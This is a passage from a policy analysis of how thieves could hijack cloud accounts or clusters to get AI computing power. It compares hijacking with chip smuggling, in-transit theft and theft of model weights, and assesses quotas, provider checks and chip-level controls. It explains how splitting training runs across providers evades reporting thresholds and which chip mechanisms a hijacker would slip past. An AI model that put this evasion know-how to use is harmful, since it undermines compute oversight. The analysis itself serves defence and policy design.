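An approved quota belongs to the account, so anyone who takes over the account can use the victim's remaining quota. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes intruders who did this in November 2025 with customers' stolen credentials. They looked up each victim's quotas and had miners running within ten minutes of getting in. They set up groups of servers that could grow to 999 machines each, then launched more servers individually to use up the remaining quota. AWS doesn't say how many machines they obtained. The quotas limited each victim's loss but didn't check who was using the account.

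Later that month, an intruder in another AWS account tried to get AI chips. Brucato and Clark report that the intruder tried five times to start a server with eight H100s. The account's permissions didn't block these attempts, but they all failed because AWS had no servers of that type available. The intruder then started a server with eight A100s and shut it down five minutes later, for unknown reasons.

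A script the intruder left in the victim's storage was meant to start training a 12-billion-parameter model on a server like this. It would probably have failed, because it tried to download its training program from an address that doesn't exist. Brucato and Clark think a language model wrote the script, and they can't tell whether the intruder wanted to train a model or resell the computing power. This may be the closest anyone is publicly known to have come to training a model on hijacked AI chips. If the script had worked, training the model from scratch on 240 billion tokens, a small amount by current standards, would have taken the server about 200 days.

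### How many accounts a thief would need

A thief needs 290 H100s for 100 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, and 2,900 to perform 10^25. The number of accounts this takes depends on each victim's chip quota, and cloud providers don't publish typical approved quotas. One server with eight H100s per account, the size the intruder tried to start, seems a reasonable assumption.

Microsoft's *Quota operations guide* supports a higher figure. It lists a default of 350 cores per server family for business customers with an enterprise agreement. Microsoft's eight-H100 servers have 96 cores each, so that quota would cover three of them, or 24 chips. This estimate is generous, since Microsoft's GPU quotas normally start at zero. The last row of the table is for a victim that is a substantial AI company.

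| Unused H100 quota per account | Accounts for 290 H100s | Accounts for 2,900 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37 | 363 |
| 24 | 13 | 121 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3 |

A criminal group might be able to hijack 37 accounts, but holding them for 100 days would be difficult. Even at the price of the slower A100 server, each victim would owe an extra $23,600 a month. If the group lost each account after 30 days, when the bill arrived, it would need about 110 more break-ins during the run to maintain the smaller fleet and about 1,100 to maintain the larger one. Many victims would notice much sooner, especially if they had set a spending alert.

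A cloud provider can also compare its customers' accounts. AWS identified the November mining campaign when its engineers saw similar techniques in several of them. A thief who held 37 accounts at one provider could lose all of them in a day. The chips would also have to be available when the thief wanted them, and the intruder in Brucato and Clark's case couldn't get even one H100 server.

Taking over one very large account would avoid most of these problems. But a company approved for thousands of H100s is probably already using them, so a thief would find little unused quota and would have to interrupt the company's own jobs to get more.

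### Splitting a run among providers

A thief who spreads stolen accounts over several clouds is harder to detect because no provider sees the whole operation. Paying customers can do the same. Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for dividing a training run among cloud providers to avoid government oversight.

The name comes from banking. American banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers make several smaller deposits to avoid the report. This is a crime even if the money was obtained legally. Egan and Heim recount that regulators didn't enforce the reporting rule between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply and customers became more evasive.

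Suppose each cloud company had to report any customer who used more than 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A customer who rented 2,900 H100s from one company for 100 days would perform 10^25 FLOP, and the company would have to report it. If the customer instead rented 580 chips from each of five companies, each would see only 2 × 10^24 FLOP and none would report anything. Scattered training is less efficient, so the customer would need some extra chips, but low-communication methods keep the losses tolerable. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer must count the same total even if the run is split, but splitting it makes a false total harder to disprove.

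Providers could uncover some structuring by comparing customer lists. Each provider already knows how many chip-hours it has billed, and could add up the hours used by customers with the same owner. Egan and Heim suggest comparing the lists with private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both lists without revealing the others. This would catch a company that rented from five clouds under its own name, but not a thief using hijacked accounts, because those accounts would belong to unrelated victims.

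Network traffic data would be more useful against thieves. The parts of a scattered training run have to exchange updates, so Kryś and colleagues suggest looking at how much data each group of chips sends and to which internet addresses. They expect this to be difficult unless providers share what they see.

American competition law may restrict such sharing, since the providers are rivals and a customer's chip-hours are commercially sensitive. But according to Egan and Heim, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have said that well-designed sharing of cyber-threat information is unlikely to raise competition concerns. Egan and Heim recommend similar guidance for computing power. Heim and colleagues also found that providers' policies already allow them to share information with other companies to prevent fraud. A provider therefore seems to have firmer grounds for warning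 competitors when it discovers a hijacked account than when it suspects a paying customer of structuring.

Privacy law is a smaller obstacle. The EU's data protection regulation protects information about people much more strictly than information about companies, so it places few limits on sharing a company's chip-hour totals. But customer checks would also collect the names and home addresses of the company's owners, which are personal data.

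### Proposals to make the checks official

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to turn what the sales teams do into a legal duty. Cloud companies would identify every customer who used about as much compute as it took to train GPT-4, find out who owned the customer and what the computing was for, and report those who matched a high-risk profile. They would count chip-hours, which they need for billing anyway, without looking at customers' data. The system would issue warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, and a customer who reached it without completing the checks would lose access.

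That threshold is far too high to catch most thieves. Someone using 2,900 stolen H100s through a single account would take 100 days to reach the 50% warning. Egan and Heim accept that the scheme would miss some dangerous models and chose a high threshold to spare ordinary customers.

Heim and colleagues propose a broader role for cloud companies, in which providers would secure the hardware, keep records of its use, verify what large customers were doing and cut off those who broke the rules. To verify a customer's activity, a provider would ask what the chips were for and compare the answer with billing records, power use and network traffic.

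Comparing a customer's declared use with the work its account actually runs could help detect hijacking, although Heim and colleagues designed the method for dishonest customers. If a company had declared that it only ran finished models, several weeks of training on its account would contradict that declaration. The method would be much weaker if the victim also trained models. In research, automated classifiers have identified different types of AI work with 95% accuracy, but mostly on jobs that the researchers ran themselves. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

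They also judge that ordinary cloud security is probably good enough against opportunists if customers do their part, but almost certainly not against state-backed hackers. This is a serious weakness because sanctioned states are among those with the most reason to steal AI computing power.

Providers have adopted little of this. Microsoft had called for customer checks before Egan and Heim wrote, but two years later Kryś and colleagues found that work on such checks and on monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with structuring. In April 2026, Ansari judged that providers' billing records could be used for oversight immediately but that customer checks needed some development, mainly because providers would have to coordinate. No large cloud company seems to have announced a check based on how much training a customer does.

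Cloud providers have put more effort into catching intruders, which also protects their income. In late 2025, AWS introduced a tool that links suspicious events across a customer's servers, and it used this kind of analysis to detect the November mining campaign. AWS recommends that customers turn on the monitoring in every account and region, including those they don't normally use.

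## Whether controls built into chips can notice a thief

Cloud providers' quotas and abuse checks protect only the chips they rent out, so they can't stop a thief who breaks into a cluster owned by a university or another company. Some researchers and lawmakers want to put controls in the chips themselves. These controls, called hardware-enabled mechanisms, are functions built into a chip or its firmware (its basic built-in software) that report on, limit or license the chip's use. Most such proposals are aimed at smuggling, in which chips end up in the wrong country, whereas a hijacker uses someone else's chips without moving them.

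### What each mechanism observes

In April 2026, Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI by how ready they are. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no new research, one that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only a concept. Five of the 20 work mainly inside the chip and might be relevant to hijacking.

| Mechanism | What it observes or limits | What an H100 already has | Ansari's rating |
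|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Roughly where the chip is | Security features that could sign replies | Near-term, in software |
| Time-limited licence | Whether the chip may still run | Secret keys and signed firmware, but no licence check | Requires R&D |
| Fixed set | Which chips can exchange data at high speed | Fast links, but no such limit | Speculative |
| Usage metering | How much computation the chip has done | Counters that aren't tamper-resistant | Requires R&D |
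| Signed proof of workload | What software is running | Signed reports on the chip itself | Requires R&D |

A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

(300,000 km per second × 0.01 seconds) ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

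away. Checks from several servers narrow down the area. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner points out that someone who delays the reply only enlarges the area where the chip might be, which looks suspicious in itself. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

A time-limited licence is a signed certificate that the chip needs in order to keep working. In one scheme, Offline Licensing, a chip would drop to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expired. Another design, by the researcher Petrie, scatters up to 10,000 tiny security blocks across the chip, each of which stops a piece of essential circuitry when a usage allowance runs out. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up only 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari suspects that each block would have to be bigger to resist physical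 attacks.

A fixed set is a group of chips that may communicate with one another at full speed. One proposal would limit all communication outside the group to less than 1 gigabyte per second.

Metering counts the operations a chip performs. The H100 already has counters that do this, but they were meant for debugging. A more secure design would put a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip to monitor every instruction and all data going in or out. Nobody has published how much this would slow the chip.

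Signed proof of workload relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the chip that even the machine's owner can't interfere with. This environment could sign a statement about the software it was running. Ansari reports that the H100's version does not support jobs spread over several GPUs, which rules out almost all large training runs.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

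A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would make some of this compulsory. Eight members of the House of Representatives from both parties introduced it in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 that would give the Commerce Department a year from the bill becoming law to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

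Despite its name, the mechanism does not have to be in the chip, because periodic audits of the site would also count. Rehman argues that inspections should be random instead, because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence.

The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill, whose final text Rehman expected that month. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support on 3 December for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the defence bill.

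The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives told Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, that tracking is feasible. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that working prototypes exist on H100s.

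Nvidia also has software that can help check where its chips are. Nvidia announced the service, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, describing it as optional and saying that its GPUs had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Customers install a program that sends data about their chips to Nvidia's cloud service. The service uses this data and communication delays to assess whether the chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

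On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The service covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time. If all of them were B200s, 100,000 would equal about 1.4% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

Neither measure would help much if someone hijacked an American company's cluster, because the Act covers chips abroad and Nvidia's requirement applies only to foreign neoclouds.

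### A hijacked cluster of 512 chips

Suppose that a company in Malaysia owns 512 H100s, which it bought legally, and that its staff use 60% of their capacity. An intruder takes over the cluster and uses the other 40% to train a model for 30 days. The intruder's run comes to

512 × 30 × 0.4 × (3.4 × 10^19) ≈ 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP,

more than three times the compute used to train INTELLECT-1. Suppose also that the chips have all five mechanisms and that these work perfectly.

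The location check detects nothing unusual. All 512 chips reply on time because they are still in Malaysia. The check measures only the distance to each chip, so it would miss an intruder working from another continent.

The licence check has the same weakness, because the owner's licence is valid and the chips run for whoever controls them. The hijacked cluster would also pass the check in a stricter bill that Foster plans to introduce in 2027. That bill would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, verified before the chip could connect.

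Both checks suit smuggling because a smuggled chip moves to a new place and a new owner. Hijacking changes only who uses the chip. To notice that, a control would have to identify people rather than chips. Passwords and other login systems are meant to do this, and the intruder has already got past them.

A licence that capped the amount of computation might do better. If the company had an allowance for 70% use, the intruder's extra work would exhaust it after 21 days, and the company would want to know why. But many owners would presumably get an allowance for full use to avoid interruptions.

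Meter readings can reveal a theft only if someone compares them with other records. Over the 30 days, the meters would record about 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP, of which the company's staff accounted for 3.1 × 10^23. A regulator who received only the total would see a busy cluster working within its capacity. The company could notice the theft by comparing the total with its list of authorised jobs. This would fail if the intruder used an employee's login, because the intruder's jobs would be on the list under that employee's name.

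The company could make this comparison without new hardware. According to Converge Digest, Fleet Intelligence records chip activity, network traffic and power use, and can display anomalies. But its program runs on the company's servers, so its figures are less trustworthy once an intruder controls those servers. An intruder would find it harder to tamper with a meter inside the chip.

Ansari thinks adapting the H100's existing counters would be the cheapest way to meter chips, but also the weakest against a hostile user. Much of Ansari's concern is about adversaries who possess the chips and can probe them or disturb their power supply. A hijacker normally can't touch the chips, and the owner wants the theft found. Fairly modest improvements to the counters might therefore be enough against hijackers, even if they would not stop a government from cheating with its own chips.

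A fixed set would not obstruct this intruder, because the 512 chips are already approved to work together. It would matter if the intruder wanted to join them to another stolen cluster over the internet. For a model the size of Covenant-72B, a full exchange of gradients is about 290 gigabytes. At 1 gigabyte per second, that would take nearly five minutes after every training step, which is far too slow for ordinary training.

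Low-communication training largely avoids this limit. Each site's compressed update for Covenant-72B was about 2 gigabytes, which would take two seconds to send at the proposed cap, after 20 minutes of training. Rahman's simulations used 100-megabit connections, an eightieth of that cap. Regulators would need a much lower cap to obstruct such training. Ansari finds no published analysis of what cap would stop advanced training while allowing legitimate scientific computing.

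A signed proof of workload could expose the intruder, but only if someone had approved a list of workloads to compare it with. Like cloud providers' checks on declared use, this would work best for a company that only ran finished models. A research group changes its programs constantly, so its list would always be out of date. The list would also have to be specific, because the intruder might well use the same popular training software as the staff.

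A proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, which Ansari also covers, would avoid part of this problem. Firmware on each chip would regularly save a snapshot of the model in training and keep a cryptographic fingerprint of it. Inspectors would then check whether the records on a sample of chips matched the training runs the owner had declared. If the intruder had used all 512 chips, checking just one might reveal a model that nobody at the company recognised. But the methods for checking these records are still at an early stage, and an inspection after the 30 days would be too late to stop the run.

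### Switching the chips off or refusing unapproved code

Licences could be more useful after someone has discovered the theft. The issuer could refuse to renew them, and under Offline Licensing the cluster would drop to 1% of its speed, so a 30-day training run would take more than eight years.

Remote shutdown adds little in an ordinary hijacking, because the owner wants the intruder gone and can disconnect the cluster. Withdrawing the licence would also stop the owner's work. Remote shutdown makes more sense if the owner can't regain control or refuses to act, or if a thief is using many clusters. A licensing body could cut off every site in a scattered training run at once, much faster than police in a dozen countries could.

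The length of the licence would determine how quickly the control could act. A 90-day licence might outlast the whole training run. A one-day licence would allow a much faster response, but every lawful cluster would have to renew daily, and a fault in the licensing system could stop them all.

Chips could instead refuse to run any code that lacks an approved signature. This would be a stronger defense than remote shutdown because it would stop the intruder before the training began. But it is hard to decide who should sign. If one employee can approve a job, an intruder who takes over that employee's account probably can too. Requiring a regulator to sign everything would make researchers wait for permission each time they changed a line of code.

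Requiring several people to sign would make a single stolen login much less useful. Ansari compares such proposals to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons, and rates them as speculative because no prototype exists. They would also need to exempt small jobs, and fine-tuning could fall under that exemption, since all 512 chips could together fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens in about three and a half minutes. The rule is easier to apply to large training runs, because the owner starts few of them and can wait for a second signature.

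### Privacy, central control and a new target

The mechanisms that could reveal the most about a thief would also reveal the most about the chip's owner. A location check based on signal delay needs no information about what the chip is computing, but usage totals might let a competitor see when a company was training a new model, and a detailed proof of workload might reveal how. Techniques for proving a claim without revealing the underlying data could help, but Ansari judges that perfect privacy and perfect verification are in fundamental tension.

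For hijacking, the simplest way to limit this drawback is to send the reports only to the owner, who is also best placed to recognise an unauthorised job. That wouldn't work for enforcing a treaty or an export control, where the owner is the suspect.

Remote shutdown raises a harder political problem, because whoever issues the licences could disable computers in other countries. At present, the United States would probably hold that power, and Ansari expects many states to find this unacceptable. China already objects to the milder measures in the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One proposal would give the power to a majority of a group of governments, but nobody has worked out the details.

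A licensing system would also give attackers a new target. Someone who stole the key that signs licences could issue their own. In Petrie's design, the key that the chip uses to check licences is permanently wired into it, so the manufacturer could not simply change it after a theft. An attacker who disrupted renewals could hold lawful clusters to ransom and might disable hundreds of thousands of chips, far more than the few hundred that the system was meant to stop thieves from using.

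Honest companies would bear some of the burden even without an attack. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that sells Nvidia hardware in Malaysia, calling the new export rules "another hurdle". Rudometkin would still adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for chips.

### Chips already in use

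Owners can install new software on most existing AI chips, but they cannot add circuits. A software location check could therefore reach many existing chips, while tamper-resistant meters and Petrie's security blocks would require new ones. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If the work had begun in April 2026, metering would be widespread by late 2031 at the earliest, and possibly not until 2034.

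Ansari also warns that governments can impose such designs only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and China is investing heavily to end its dependence on those companies.

Even software doesn't cover some older chips. Converge Digest lists the H100's generation and two later ones as compatible with Fleet Intelligence. That list excludes the A100s that attackers hijacked in ShadowRay 2.0. Only the two later generations can cryptographically prove their integrity to the service. As newer chips get better controls, a thief would have more reason to look for clusters of older ones, which would still be good enough for many training runs.

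## Theft of computing power compared with smuggling, front companies and stolen models

Someone who wants computing power for AI has alternatives to hijacking it. They can smuggle chips, steal them in transit or rent them through a front company. They can also avoid most of the computing by stealing a finished model, training a copy on its answers or downloading one for free. If everyone who might hijack a cluster has an easier option, hijacking matters little as a loophole, even if the rules cover it badly.

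### Smuggled chips

Smuggling has moved far more computing power than any known hijacking. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and 14,000 times the maximum possible computing power of the largest ShadowRay 2.0 cluster.

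Epoch AI combined two estimates of chip smuggling. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say went missing from legal supply chains, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the amount each one sells. Their medians were 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, which is fairly close for such different methods.

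The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists detect between 10% and 80% of all smuggling, with a median of 25%, a guess based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total, and one of them is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of the at least 136,000 chips Megaspeed had imported. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the chips. If Nvidia is right, the alleged total falls by more than a third.

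Other evidence suggests that smuggling is widespread even if Megaspeed is excluded. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that, in customs data for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of government records for diverted chips and concluded that its count was almost certainly too low.

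The other large case involves the American server maker Supermicro. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accuses a co-founder and two associates of using a company in South-East Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers, many of which went on to China. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers for inspectors to find. One of the three, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026).

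At least $510 million worth of these servers allegedly reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI's figures for the case work out at about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, so that shipment would have contained around 29,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days. Prosecutors unsealed the indictment ten months later, by which time the buyers could have completed three such runs.

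Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counts eleven people charged in four American cases since November 2025.

| Case | Value cited | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million of it sent to China | About 141,000 H100-equivalents for the full $2.5 billion |
| Earthmade Computer | $300 million | Unknown |
| Hao Global | $160 million exported or attempted | 1,776 H100-equivalents believed to have reached China |
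| Janford Realtor | $3.89 million in payments | 400 A100s, or 126 H100-equivalents |

Dennis puts the total at roughly $974 million, counting only the $510 million for Supermicro. The total is only a rough guide because it mixes completed shipments, attempted shipments and payments. Even the smallest case, run from a Florida company named like an estate agency, moved more than twice as much computing power as the largest ShadowRay 2.0 cluster could have had.

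Smuggling takes money, brokers and false papers more than technical skill. Buyers may pay 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Large orders can also look suspicious. Grunewald points out that $2.5 billion of servers would need over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while Thailand, where the buyer was reportedly based, has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

A hijacker who is discovered loses access to the chips at once, whereas a smuggler's customer can often keep using them for years. By the time investigators uncover a smuggling ring, many of the chips are already in China, where selling them is legal.

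### Hardware stolen in transit

Thieves in the United States have started stealing data-centre equipment on its way to the buyer. *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an NBC report that they took over $100 million of equipment between June and October 2026. NBC identified about two dozen thefts since 2025. In one, a driver rammed an unmarked police car that was escorting a trailer in Georgia, and $13 million of equipment disappeared.

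Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* describes a $38 million theft in Reno, Nevada. *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the total at $150 million, probably over a longer period. In November, *$11.4M shipment of Nvidia cargo stolen in California heist* (ABC News, 2026) reported another theft, in Oakland. *Thieves Make Off With $11.4 Million in NVIDIA Hardware* (Bild, 2026) adds that the load was six pallets and that the authorities haven't said which products they held.

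Much of the $100 million of equipment was something other than AI servers. TechSpot reported in August 2026 that one load stolen in April consisted of 34,560 optical cables and 96 network switch modules, and that police in California had seized stolen cooling equipment. If the whole $100 million had been AI servers at the price in the Supermicro case, it would equal about 5,600 H100-equivalents, far more than any known hijacked fleet.

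The stolen hardware is also spread across many thefts, and the thieves seem to want to sell it rather than use it. Anyone who wanted to train a model with it would have to collect matching servers and networking equipment, then find a building with enough power. Location checks and chip licences could help against this kind of theft, because the owner can report which chips are missing.

### Taking the model instead of the chips

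A model's parameters are the product of all the computation used to train it, and they take up little space. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each occupy one terabyte. Someone who stole a model of that size could run it on two servers with eight 80-gigabyte chips each. Renting the servers would cost about $1,200 to $1,500 a day at Oligo's prices for A100s, compared with at least $670 million for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Even if the chips were H100s, they would not exceed the limit of 16 that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets for unregistered clusters.

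*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, identifies 38 ways an attacker might gain access to a model's parameters and sets out five levels of security. The first should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal syndicates and many insiders, and the fifth should stop the most capable states even when the theft is a top priority. They judged that the fifth level was not yet achievable and that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. If that is still true, a few states could probably steal a leading model with enough effort.

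The best-known leaks of model parameters came from people who had been given access. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA models with approved researchers, someone posted a copy online. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that Mistral had supplied for early testing. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an outsider stealing the parameters of a leading closed model. Intruders do come across less valuable models, such as those in the 240-gigabyte archive that Oligo found exposed in ShadowRay 2.0.

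Someone who breaks into a very large cluster could also try to steal a model instead of training one. Few organisations have enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and many of those that do are AI companies with leading models. An intruder at one of these companies could spend 100 days secretly training a model, or try to copy a better one in hours. Companies usually guard their models more closely than their ordinary servers, so the intruder might be able to use the chips but not reach the model's parameters. But copying is so much quicker that a capable intruder would surely try it first.

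A stolen model loses much of its value as free ones improve. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind in cyber capability, as Epoch AI estimated, someone who steals a model for hacking gets it about half a year before a comparable one is free to download. That lead could matter a great deal to a state in a crisis but very little to a gang that sends fraudulent emails.

Training a new model on an existing model's answers, as Anthropic accuses Alibaba and others of doing, copies the existing model without breaking into its developer's systems. The copy is usually weaker, and training it still requires chips. This method mostly suits companies that already develop models.

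Downloading an open-weight model is the easiest option. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1-405B, and anyone can download the result. Even with 150 A100s at full use, the largest ShadowRay 2.0 cluster would need about 65 years to perform that much computation. Hijacking machines to train a model therefore makes sense only if the thief wants a capability that free models lack and that further training wouldn't add to them.

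### The seven routes side by side

| Route | Scale on record | Cost and skill | How long the gain lasts | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into clusters | At most about 47 H100-equivalents in the largest cluster of ShadowRay 2.0 | Little money, but repeated hacking | Hours to months | Likely during a long run, and ends access at once |
| Smuggled chips | About 660,000 H100-equivalents in China by the end of 2025 | Up to twice the normal price, plus brokers and false papers | Years | Perhaps one chip in four, often after delivery |
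| Rental through a front company | Unknown, but open rentals have been large | Full rent and a convincing business | Length of the contract | The provider can switch off the chips |
| Physical theft | Over $100 million of equipment from June to October 2026 | Little money, but a gang and often inside information | Years, if the thief can install it | The owner notices immediately but may not find it |
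| Theft of model parameters | Leaks, but no confirmed theft of a leading closed model | Very skilled hackers or an insider | Until free models catch up | The thief keeps the copy |
| Copying through outputs | Allegedly 151 million exchanges in three months | Many accounts, and chips for training | Until free models catch up | The provider closes the accounts |
| Open-weight download | Open to anyone | Free, with little skill | Permanent | Normally legal |

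Intrusion is cheap, but it provides limited computing power for a limited time. Scale and duration matter most for training a model and less for running one.

### What $6.3 billion would buy

North Korea has the skill to hijack computers and a strong reason to do so, since few companies can lawfully sell it chips. It also steals a great deal of money. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group for taking more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in an attack the FBI dates to about 29 October 2026 (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

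Rahman puts the price of an H100 at $25,000, multiplies it by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, and multiplies that by 1.23 to cover the network connecting the servers. Each chip therefore costs

$25,000 × 1.64 × 1.23 ≈ $50,400,

and the stolen money would pay for

$6.3 billion ÷ $50,400 ≈ 125,000 H100s.

In 100 days, the cluster could perform about 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly as much as Epoch AI estimates xAI used to train Grok 4. It would be more than 2,600 times as powerful as the largest ShadowRay 2.0 cluster.

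Black-market prices would not change the figure much. In three deals that Epoch AI lists, buyers in China paid about $48,000 to $52,000 per H100-equivalent. Newer chips offer more computing power per dollar, so the true number could be considerably higher.

But North Korea would first have to turn the stolen cryptocurrency into money that a chip dealer would accept. The FBI has published the addresses that hold the funds and asked exchanges to block them. Greig reports that the hackers spent days swapping the funds in thousands of apparently automated transactions. Some of the money will probably be frozen, and launderers will want a share. North Korea would also have to weigh chips against other spending. Radcliffe (2026), in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, notes that stolen cryptocurrency has become a major source of funds for the country's weapons programmes.

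Finding a seller would be just as difficult. A 2017 United Nations resolution bans countries from selling North Korea machinery and electrical equipment, including computers. A smuggler could ignore the ban, but 125,000 H100s is almost as much computing power as the whole Supermicro case allegedly involved. That operation took two years and the help of a senior executive at the manufacturer. The chips would also draw more than 150 megawatts before cooling, in a country short of electricity, and would need engineers to keep them working together.

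A smaller purchase is much more realistic. One dealer in China described an order for 2,000 chips, according to a New York Times report that Epoch AI cites. At $50,000 each, the chips would cost $100 million, less than 2% of the money taken from Binance. If North Korea lost nine-tenths of that money, it could still pay for six such orders. Its agents could keep the chips in another country, or use a front company to rent chips instead.

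Matching the largest ShadowRay 2.0 cluster would take only 47 H100s, which would cost about $2.4 million. The hackers who robbed Binance could presumably break into AI clusters too, but stealing money is a far more profitable use of their time. Even after losing much of the money to laundering, they could use the proceeds of one successful robbery to buy more computing power than all the known hijacked clusters combined, and they could keep it.

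### Who would choose hijacking

An individual has little reason to hijack a cluster. A gaming computer can run a fairly capable open-weight model, and someone who needs a bigger model can rent a chip for a few dollars an hour.

A large state has even less use for hijacked computing power. If smugglers have brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, 2,900 hijacked H100s, enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, would add less than half a per cent to that total. China can also make chips, buy some legally and use others abroad. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A large state that wants its hackers to help it advance in AI would do much better to have them steal a leading model. Hijacking might make more sense as sabotage, to slow a rival's research, but then the computing power would be incidental.

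Hijacking makes more sense for a small state under sanctions. Such a state has trouble spending its money and importing chips, and it may lack the electricity to run them. A hijacked cluster avoids all three problems because someone else has already bought it, installed it and connected it to the grid. The state also doesn't have to trust a smuggler or launder money, and its hackers can work from inside the country.

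This is a real advantage, but no known hijacking has captured nearly enough chips to train a leading model. A state like North Korea can download weaker models for free. If it wants a better one, the same hackers could try to steal it, and they would need to succeed only once. It would therefore probably use hijacked machines to run or fine-tune models rather than to train new ones.

A criminal group that already controls many servers has the best reason of anyone to use hijacked machines for AI. Suppose it has been mining cryptocurrency on them and now wants to run thousands of copies of an open-weight model for a week to attack companies or defraud people. Smuggling chips would take too long. Buying 2,300 A100s with servers and networking would cost about $32 million at Rahman's prices, far too much for a week's work, and even renting them would cost more than $1 million. The hijacked machines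 are already running, so switching them from mining to AI would cost the group only the lost mining income.

The main alternative would be stolen access to a hosted model, which the provider can cut off. A group whose work would quickly attract the provider's attention might well prefer to run a weaker model on machines it controls. State hackers who wanted to disguise an attack as ordinary crime could do the same.

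This case is plausible, but it depends on a fleet that nobody is known to have. If the largest ShadowRay 2.0 cluster really contained 150 A100s, it could run about 660 agents under the assumptions that gave 710 H100s for 10,000 agents. Renting 150 A100s for a week would cost $76,000 to $101,000. Many criminal groups can afford that, so the main benefit of hijacking at this scale is that it leaves no rental records.

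The ranking also depends on the other routes staying open. If governments stopped most smuggling, identified the people behind front companies and forced AI companies to protect their models much better, a sanctioned state would have more reason to hijack clusters. It would still have to find a cluster with enough chips and keep its owner from noticing.

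## How the amount of stealable compute is changing

The comparisons so far use the chips, criminals and training methods of 2025 and 2026, and all of these are changing quickly. Whether a thief can train a given model depends on a ratio:

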